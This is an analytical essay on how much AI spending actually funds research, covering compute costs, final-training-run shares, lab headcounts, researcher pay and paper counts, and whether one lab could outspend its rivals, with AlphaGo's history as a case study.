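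Labs pay more when they need computing in a hurry. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than comparable computing under its multi-year agreements. The premium helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Some of the growth in its spending therefore reflects higher prices for urgent computing more than additional machines.

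### From dollars to computing

Economists correct for changing prices by dividing a sum of money by a price index. For AI the relevant price is the cost of a unit of computing, which can fall even when components become more expensive, because each new generation of chips does more work.

Epoch AI's estimates of the amount of computing sold allow this correction. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by the chip's peak speed relative to the H100, the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024, to get a number of "H100-equivalents". One of Google's seventh-generation AI chips, for instance, counts as about 2.3. *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90 percent range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

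Suppose the world installed 100 units of new AI computing power in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that new installations were 2.7 times as large in 2025, or 270 units. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If installations grow at that rate in 2026, they will reach 675 units that year.

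| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex | $241 billion | $416 billion | $777 billion |
| New computing (2024 = 100) | 100 | 270 | 675 |
| Capex per unit of computing | $2.41 billion | $1.54 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Cost of the new computing at 2024 prices | $241 billion | $651 billion | $1,627 billion |

The cost per unit of computing, which is capex divided by the computing installed, fell by 36 percent in 2025 and by about 25 percent in 2026. The last row shows what each year's computing would have cost at the 2024 cost per unit. Over the two years, capex slightly more than tripled, while the computing installed each year grew almost sevenfold. A dollar still buys more computing each year because better chips have more than made up for higher component prices, though the improvement seems to be getting smaller.

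The example is rough because it divides all of the hyperscalers' capex, including ordinary cloud equipment, by AI chips, some of which other companies own. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of AI computing rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, so their own purchases probably grew faster than the world total and the true fall in cost may be larger. The figure for 2026 could also be too high. Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

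The total stock of AI computing matters as well as new purchases, because researchers can keep using chips from earlier years. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The stock had tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated how many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) the world's chips could run. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips have improved much more at running trained models than their peak speeds suggest, so the value of a dollar's worth of chips depends on what they are used for.

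## How much of that money pays for research?

Most AI spending does not pay for research. In 2025, the five largest frontier labs probably used about $25 billion of research compute, meaning computing for experiments, data generation and training rather than for serving customers. Hyperscalers spent $416 billion on capex that year. Most research compute goes to experiments and other preparatory work, and a much smaller part goes to the final training runs that produce released models.

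### From data center to lab

About 80 cents of each dollar a hyperscaler spends on an AI data center buys chips and other equipment, according to Tully. The company then uses the chips for its own services or rents them out. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably goes to users other than the frontier labs that develop leading models, so much of the money pays for computing those labs don't use.

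OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Anthropic's suppliers as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI's leaked accounts show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use some of their parent companies' own chips.

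Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, and that the $50 billion it plans to spend on computing in 2026 is about triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with around $8 billion for research. Anthropic spent about $4 billion on research computing that year, bringing the total for the two labs to about $12 billion. Together they had a little under half of the computing that the five largest labs were using at the end of 2025. If the other three used a similar share of theirs for research, all five spent about $25 billion on research computing, equal to 6 percent of hyperscaler capex.

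The 6 percent is a rough ratio rather than a true share, because a chip's full price enters capex in the year of purchase, while a lab pays rent on it for several years. Capex therefore runs ahead of use when purchases are growing quickly. The estimate also leaves out universities, smaller companies, Chinese developers and researchers' pay. But the errors would have to be very large for research spending to come close to capex. Capex has nearly reached the trillions that Christiano expected, but research spending has grown much less since 2021, when he estimated it at about $10 billion a year.

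### Company budgets

Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
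| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | | 27% | 15% |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies. The Chinese companies spent little on serving models because they had few paying customers. MiniMax's revenue was $53 million over the period and Z.ai's was $27 million.

Anthropic's column is the least certain, because Epoch AI took it from press reports of the company's projections. The reports gave $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, so Epoch AI counted the other 60 percent of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue, or $2.7 billion, as serving costs.

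Anthropic's prospectus helps check the total in Epoch AI's breakdown. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the prospectus reports $4.4 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter was about $2.0 billion, which Tully reports was 0.69 times computing costs, so those costs were about $3.0 billion. The year's total was therefore about $7.3 billion, fairly close to Epoch AI's $6.8 billion. This supports the total but not the split between research and serving.

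The same expense line reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. In the third quarter it was $9.9 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter, so the line made up 56 percent of them. Without a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations, the share would be about 64 percent. But the line covers serving as well as research, so we can only infer the research part from the margin.

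The margin must have risen since 2025, because at 40 percent, serving would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter, more than the whole computing bill. At 60 percent, it would have cost $6.8 billion and left $3.1 billion for research, about a third of the bill. Palazzolo uses a much higher figure, 85 percent, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the gross margin on all revenue, serving cost only $2.5 billion and research took about three-quarters of the bill. But companies define margins differently, and a margin that leaves out the cost of free users would understate the cost of serving. Anthropic could plausibly have spent between $3 billion and $7 billion on research compute that quarter.

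Growth in a lab's computing bill therefore doesn't reliably show how fast its research is growing. In November 2026, Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's spending on research compute seems to have grown more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $8 billion in 2025, because more than half of the increase in its computing spending went to running models for users.

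The boundary between research and serving is also becoming less clear. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Running a finished model for a researcher takes the same kind of computing as running it for a customer, but it contributes to research. Counting all such use as serving would understate research effort, and by more each month.

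### What final training runs cost

The best evidence on how labs use their research compute is a March 2026 study from Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending went to final training runs at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI estimate came from earlier Epoch AI work. For the Chinese companies, they took total research compute spending from the share-sale documents and estimated the cost of each released model themselves.

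They started with the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, and converted it into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They used the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, about 10^15 operations per second.

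Training a model that needs 3 × 10^24 operations takes 3.4 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilization and costs $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour. The most favorable values in both ranges lower the cost to $3.6 million, and the least favorable raise it to $17 million. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values to carry this uncertainty through to the totals. Each time, they applied one price and one level of utilization to all models, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions. Errors therefore don't average out across models, and the final ranges are wide.

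A company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so each year of spending was compared with the models that came out one quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share for final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
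| Research compute per dollar of final runs | about $10 | about $4 | about $8 |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is too low because it excludes the cost of training these models but still includes the research behind them. The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's breakdown of company budgets puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu give about the same amount for a full year. If the nine-month period is correct, a year's spending was closer to $190 million and final runs took about 17 percent.

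Z.ai's research total includes only fees to outside computing providers. The company also owns some equipment, so final runs' true share may be below 12.3 percent.

The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. In this stage of training, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that score well. It uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers. The study's main text assumes chip utilization of 5 to 20 percent for this stage, but its appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's assumption as under the main text's.

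The shares also measure money, not computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for bugs. If OpenAI's other research got half as much computation per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18 percent of the computation, compared with 10 percent of the money. None of these corrections would make final runs most of the research at OpenAI.

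The results suggest that older estimates of development costs are too low for recent models. Cottier and colleagues, for example, assumed a multiple of 1.2 to 4, while OpenAI's in 2024 was about 10. The two aren't strictly comparable, since a company's total includes projects that never led to a model, but a company looking for improvements has to pay for those projects too.

Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. They can read published research, train on the output of leading models, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. This should let them spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to test the idea.

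### One approach or many?

About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than the final training runs of released models. So the simple version of the misallocation argument, that AI money only buys bigger training runs, was false for OpenAI that year. But not all of that nine-tenths was exploration. It includes generating training data and large runs for models that OpenAI released later or never released. A failed attempt at a bigger model would also count, even if the only new thing about it was its size.

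The money spent on exploration could also have gone to a narrow range of ideas. Researchers explore within an existing approach when they try a different mix of training text, adjust how fast a model learns, or train a series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. They can also test new approaches, such as a network that keeps learning after its release or a system that doesn't learn by predicting text at all. A lab could spend billions of dollars on the first kind of experiment without trying any of the second.

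Epoch AI's categories, such as scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research, do not separate these kinds of exploration, and no other public source does. Separating them would take some judgment. For example, reinforcement learning is quite different from predicting text, but labs apply it to the same transformers.

A small budget share for new approaches would not by itself prove neglect, because the share needed depends on how early good ideas can be recognized. One percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was $50 million, enough for about ten training runs at GPT-3's original price of $4.6 million. If a promising idea shows its value in small tests, $50 million could pay for hundreds of those tests. But if a new approach beats the transformer only at the scale of the latest models, a single fair test might cost more than $50 million.

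A lab could settle much of the question by publishing a summary of its computing records for one year. The summary would need to group experiments into projects and give four facts about each:

- how much computing it used;
- whether it kept the transformer and the usual training method, or replaced one of them;
- the largest scale at which researchers tested it;
- whether the lab used the result in a later model, and how much computing that saved.

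An outside auditor could sort the projects by rules fixed in advance and publish only the totals, so the lab would not have to reveal its methods. The computing totals would show how much the lab explores beyond its main approach. The savings would show whether, with failures counted, new approaches return more per dollar than variants of the old one. The records could not show the value of ideas that nobody at the lab had tried.

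## How many researchers and papers has it added?

The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly than spending on computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff was roughly 28 times its 2023 average, and its computing bill was about 90 times its 2023 average. Across the field, submissions to the three main machine learning conferences slightly more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. These figures matter to Christiano's argument because people choose which ideas to try.

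### Staff at three labs

The firmest headcount comes from Anthropic's accounts. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, which implies about 5,300 employees. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months. Total revenue in that period was about $35 billion, which implies nearly the same headcount.

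Earlier counts come mostly from the press. In 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 employees since the start of the year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770 since February. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had about 1,700 employees and that 80 percent of them had joined since the release of ChatGPT, so it had around 340 at the release. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that it had passed 3,000 employees. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

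| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 85 | about 340 | |
| End of 2023 | about 300 | 770 | |
| 2024 | | about 1,700 | about 4,000 |
| Mid-2025 | | over 3,000 | |
| Early 2026 | about 4,200 | about 4,500 | |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 5,300 | | |

The Google DeepMind figure is inferred from Time's August 2024 report that nearly 200 employees, about 5 percent of the staff, had signed a letter against military contracts. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic, with thousands of employees each, were still well behind Google DeepMind in headcount. But Google formed the division in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, so much of its apparent growth since 2022 came from combining existing research staff.

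Outside counts of a company's staff can differ widely. Guo, Ao and colleagues, writing for an investment firm's research site, listed 4,155 Anthropic employees in February 2026. A profile by Palazzolo, last updated in May, gave around 3,000. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk by a quarter in three months, so the profile probably uses an older count. Epoch AI warns that reported counts may be months old, and its calculations of revenue per employee assume that staff have kept growing at the recent rate. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* found that market research firms also tend to report higher numbers than journalists do, but could not explain the difference.

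### How many of them do research?

None of the three labs regularly publishes a count of its researchers. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database is meant to count full-time permanent staff, which excludes people hired to label data. For Google, it covers only the main AI division. OpenAI's total includes sales, legal and support staff whose counterparts at Google work outside that division, so comparing the two totals overstates the relative size of OpenAI's research operation.

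Job advertisements suggest that research is a shrinking part of Anthropic and OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the positions the labs had open in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's openings and 7 percent of OpenAI's. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip design were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, perhaps 50 of them in research.

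Denain and Hutcheson point out that job openings are a poor guide to existing staff, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. Labs also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. The 7 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 7 percent of OpenAI's employees do research, but it does suggest that total headcount has been growing faster than research headcount.

The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000. Google's list includes engineers, data specialists and others whom a university would leave off a paper, and many of those listed spent only part of their time on the project. Even so, a frontier model in 2025 clearly took the work of many more technical people than one in 2020.

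### Conference papers and preprints

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the three largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Their submission counts vary a little depending on how withdrawn papers are handled, so the figures here are rounded.

| Year | ICLR | ICML | NeurIPS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,400 | 5,600 | 10,400 | 19,400 |
| 2023 | 5,000 | 6,500 | 12,300 | 23,800 |
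| 2024 | 7,300 | 9,500 | 15,700 | 32,500 |
| 2025 | 11,600 | 12,100 | 21,600 | 45,300 |

The total grew by about a third each year. ICLR then received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, two-thirds more than for 2025.

Submissions to the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, rose similarly, from about 15,500 a month in 2022 to 40,363 in September 2026, by arXiv's own count. On October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. Under the cap, that many papers needed at least 21,000 different submitters, so a few prolific accounts can't explain the record. But arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and other fields, so its total is a poor measure of AI research alone.

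Conference submission totals count many papers more than once. The three conferences reject roughly three-quarters of what they receive, and authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference a few months later. If authors resubmit more often than they used to, the total rises without any new research.

Counts of public papers also miss much of the research at the labs with the most money. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training method. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Even when an experiment is cheap, a lab may keep secret a result that a university group would normally publish.

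AI-written text, by contrast, inflates the paper count. Weixin Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and colleagues estimated that language models had helped write 22 percent of computer science abstracts by September 2024. Much of this was probably editing, which saves time but doesn't replace research. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, judged about 1 percent of ICLR 2026 submissions to be entirely AI-written and 9 percent to be more than half AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and because they rely on writing style, they can't show whether a person or an AI had the idea.

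By late 2026 AI systems were also producing research. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch. That is more than a third as many papers as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together received in an average two weeks of 2025, and each one took very little human work. A doubling of papers was reasonable evidence of a large increase in human effort until about 2023, but it no longer is.

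### What researchers' pay shows

Anthropic's monthly cost per employee works out to $1.28 million a year. That is an average across all employees, and leading researchers can earn far more. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that summer that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. Kabir mentions another Meta recruit who left in September 2026 after one year, and whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

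Large computing budgets help explain such offers. OpenAI used about $8 billion worth of research compute in 2025, so a researcher who found a way to get the same results with 1 percent less would have saved $80 million. In 2017, when OpenAI spent about $8 million on cloud computing, a 1 percent saving would have been worth $80,000. Pay for top researchers can therefore rise enormously even if they are no better than before.

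A company may also pay for what a recruit knows about a rival's methods, or to weaken the rival. Hiring for these reasons doesn't add to the field's research. When Meta hires someone from OpenAI, the number of AI researchers stays the same and the cost of employing them goes up. High pay does attract people from physics, mathematics and finance, but they need time to learn the field, and few people have trained frontier models.

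This looks like the shortage of people that Christiano predicted, although computing is scarce too. Anthropic spent almost six times as much on computing as on staff in the third quarter of 2026, and it paid a premium to get some of that computing quickly. A company held back only by a lack of researchers would have little reason to do that. Money spent on bidding up pay doesn't test any additional ideas, which is the important point for the argument about easy gains.

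### Dividing research spending by wages

Economists have a standard way to keep higher pay from looking like more research. They divide research spending by the pay of skilled workers:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ yearly pay of a skilled worker

If a budget triples from $1 billion to $3 billion while skilled pay rises from $100,000 to $150,000, the number of effective researchers only doubles, from 10,000 to 20,000.

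Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used this method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured skilled pay by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. They found, for example, that keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling on schedule took 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Dividing spending by wages is better than counting researchers because it includes spending on equipment and, if pay reflects ability, gives more weight to abler researchers.

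In AI, the result depends heavily on whose wage goes into the formula. The Meta recruit with $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year. The formula counts this person as 500 researchers at a general skilled wage of $125,000, but as one researcher at the going rate for someone of that reputation. Using a general wage makes sense if the high pay reflects rare ability, and using an AI researcher's wage makes sense if the pay reflects a bidding war. Both explanations are probably partly true.

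Dividing a computing budget by wages understates how much more computing researchers have, because wages have risen while the price of a unit of computing has fallen. A price index for computing would correct this, but then the computing and salary parts of the budget need separate indexes.

### One company measured four ways

Anthropic's growth from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 shows how far the measures can diverge. Its headcount, total computing bill and recent staff costs are known fairly well. The rest of the calculation needs some assumptions, which are only meant to be plausible:

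- Half of Anthropic's 190 or so employees did research in 2023, and a third of its 5,300 did in 2026.
- An employee cost $500,000 a year in 2023, and researchers cost the same as the company average in both years.
- Research took $350 million of the $433 million computing bill in 2023. Revenue was only $41 million that year, so serving customers probably cost little.
- Research compute ran at $20 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, the middle of the plausible range.
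- A unit of computing cost half as much in 2026 as in 2023, and skilled pay in the wider economy rose 13 percent.

On these assumptions, annual spending on research compute and researchers' pay grew from $398 million to about $22 billion. The $22 billion figure seems reasonable given Anthropic's accounts. R&D World puts the company's research and development expenses at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $19.5 billion, and spending was still rising.

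| Measure of effort | 2023 | Third quarter of 2026, yearly rate | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 95 | 1,770 | 19-fold | 4.2 |
| Research spending divided by Anthropic's own pay | 800 effective researchers | 17,400 effective researchers | 22-fold | 4.4 |
| Research spending, adjusted for general skilled pay | $398 million | $19.7 billion | 50-fold | 5.6 |
| Research compute at 2023 prices | $350 million | $40 billion | 114-fold | 6.8 |

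Anthropic's research compute could have grown anywhere from about 70-fold to 160-fold, because the estimate of its current level is so wide. Even the low end is more than three times the growth in researchers. Anthropic grew unusually fast, so these multiples don't describe the whole field.

Estimates of returns to research compare progress with the number of times effort has doubled, so they depend on how effort is measured. Suppose Anthropic's methods became 64 times as efficient over the period, which is six doublings. Dividing six by the number of doublings in researchers gives 1.4 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, while dividing by the number of doublings in research compute gives 0.9. Efficiency would have grown faster than the number of researchers but slower than research compute, so returns would look slightly disappointing only by the second measure.

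The number of researchers is the better measure for Christiano's argument if a typical easy gain needs only a clever person and a small experiment. By that measure, Anthropic's search for such gains has grown about 20-fold since 2023. Research compute is the better measure if ideas show their value only in large experiments, and by that measure the search has grown about 100-fold. Growth in spending therefore overstates how thorough the search has been for easy gains that small teams could find.

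### Should AI systems count as researchers?

All four measures become harder to interpret once AI systems do part of the research. An analyst note from PitchBook reports that over 80 percent of Anthropic's production code goes through Claude, and that engineers there ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. This doesn't mean they do eight times as much research, because some of the code may not have been thought worth writing by hand, and engineers still have to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

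An AI system's work can be counted by what it costs or by what the human work it replaces would have cost. Suppose an agent uses $20 of computing to run an experiment that would have taken a researcher 20 hours, at a cost of $10,000. The agent added $20 of effort by the first measure and $10,000, or 500 times as much, by the second. The first measure makes a large increase in research look trivial, while the second overstates the increase if the lab would never have paid a person to run the experiment.

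A third option is to treat AI as a tool that makes researchers more productive, as economists usually treat a better microscope. Measured effort then stays the same and returns to research appear to rise, whereas counting AI systems as additional researchers makes measured effort rise sharply and returns appear to fall. Progress is the same either way, so a trend in measured returns after about 2025 may reflect little more than this choice.

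Counting AI agents as researchers could also count the same work twice, because the chips they run on may already be included in research compute. The problem is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling every month, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months.

Labs have the records needed to separate these quantities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. This information is already needed, because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo. For estimating research effort, the most useful report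 would list human working hours, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents separately, so that economists could calculate returns with and without the agents.

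## Can one developer still jump ahead by outspending the rest?

A developer can leap ahead of its rivals by having a new idea, or by far outspending them on a problem they have neglected. The two often go together, because money pays for the experiments that make an idea work. But the world's supply of chips and capital is limited, so researchers can estimate an upper limit on how far ahead spending could take a developer, which they can't do for a new idea.

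AlphaGo, the Go program Yudkowsky repeatedly cited, was the product of both money and ideas. Its history shows how much a large budget can do in a field that has had very little funding.

### How far AlphaGo broke the trend

Go players measure differences in skill in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Christiano said that programs had improved by about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found an average gain of 84 rating points a year since the 1970s. It converted ranks to points using the European Go Federation's scale, on which one amateur rank, or roughly one stone, is worth about 100 points, so the two estimates nearly agree. But the early data are weak. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from the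 Go programmer David Fotland that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no proper ratings.

In 2012 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, and it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind rated its programs on an Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four.

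| Version | Date | Chips used in play | DeepMind's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | October 2015 | 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips | 5,185 |

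Yudkowsky wrote in early 2016 that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was at least ten years ahead of the trend. Christiano disagreed. By his count, the version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, which was close to what the trend predicted by then, and one of those stones came from extra hardware during play. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

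Christiano did accept that the later versions broke the trend. The best of them was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 on DeepMind's scale. He put the earlier rate of progress at 200 points a year, so the field had made 16 years of progress in five. After discounting for better hardware and for the inflated ratings that programs get from playing against themselves, he put the field about ten years ahead of schedule. That is a jump by almost any standard, so the remaining dispute is about its cause.

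### Did DeepMind buy the jump or invent it?

DeepMind has not published a budget for AlphaGo, but its company accounts give some idea of the scale. City AM's *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* reports administrative spending, largely wages, of £54 million in 2015 and £164 million in 2016. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* puts staff and related costs alone at £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016.

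Most of this money went to other projects. If Go took a tenth of DeepMind's staff costs in 2015, that was £4.4 million, enough to pay 44 programmers £100,000 each for a year. One programmer did most of the work on Zen, one of the strongest earlier programs. DeepMind also had far more computing for training. Training AlphaGo Zero took about half as much computing as GPT-3 later did, and would have cost roughly $6 million at 2017 prices.

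Extra hardware during play explains little of the gain. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added only about 250 points, and the much stronger programs of 2017 played on four chips. The money mattered earlier, when it paid for people and training.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shulman said he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol largely because DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. He had also seen AlphaGo's result against Fan Hui by then, so he was partly extrapolating from a system that already worked.

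The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives more support to the view that new ideas were responsible. It sorts Go programs into three families. Programs with hand-written rules, such as GNU Go, reached a medium amateur level. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations, became strong amateurs. Programs that combined this search with neural networks surpassed every human. It is hard to believe that any budget would have raised GNU Go to that level.

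But most of AlphaGo's ideas were not new. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces two of its main techniques to the 1990s: learning through self-play (1997) and using a neural network to narrow down which moves to consider (1999). Nobody had run those earlier systems at nearly AlphaGo's scale. Most Go researchers outside DeepMind did not expect a champion-level program soon, even though the main parts had already been published.

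Programmers had worked much harder on chess than on Go. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in strength among chess programs, but only 49 percent among Go programs. This fits Christiano's view that in a crowded field nobody gets far from the trend, though the poor early ratings for Go could also have produced some of the difference. The other 51 percent of the variation in Go includes differences in staff and effort as well as ideas.

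The best explanation for AlphaGo's jump is that it combined fairly old ideas with the first large budget anyone had given them. Deep networks had become practical only around 2012, so the full combination had not been available for long. Christiano said that such jumps happen when a large lab takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that a field needs far less than trillions of dollars of investment to prevent them. AI as a whole passed that level of investment years ago. The remaining way to get such a jump would be for one lab to outspend the others by as large a factor as DeepMind did.

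### How much computing could one lab take?

Computing is the easiest part of a lab's budget to compare with the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. It had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, out of 12 million to 16 million worldwide. The world figure is uncertain mainly because chips take some months to go from sale to use. Anthropic had the equivalent of a million H100s or more, and Elon Musk's xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. The five largest labs, which are these three and the ones inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world total.

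No lab had a commanding lead. OpenAI had at most 1.7 times as much computing power as Anthropic. Its computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so it was less than five months ahead by this measure.

Suppose that OpenAI had suddenly acquired all the AI computing in the world. Its supply would have grown by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.15 to 1 ÷ 0.10, or 6.7 to 10. The time it would need to grow by a factor m at the usual rate is

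years = log(m) ÷ log(4)

which gives 1.4 to 1.7 years. Even this impossible purchase would have brought forward less than two years of growth.

A determined lab could also concentrate its existing computing on final training runs, which the sum leaves out. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research in 2025, and about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs. If both shares still held, it could make its final runs much larger by turning away customers and canceling experiments.

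| What OpenAI would do | What would grow | Increase | Years of growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over Anthropic's computing | Total computing | about 1.6-fold | 0.3 |
| Take all AI computing in the world | Total computing | 6.7- to 10-fold | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Also stop serving customers | Research compute | 13- to 20-fold | 1.9 to 2.2 |
| Also cancel every experiment | Computing for final runs | 140- to 210-fold | 3.6 to 3.9 |

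The project in the last row would produce a substantially larger model. It would also be reckless, because the lab would give up its revenue and commit the world's chips to methods it had never tested near that scale.

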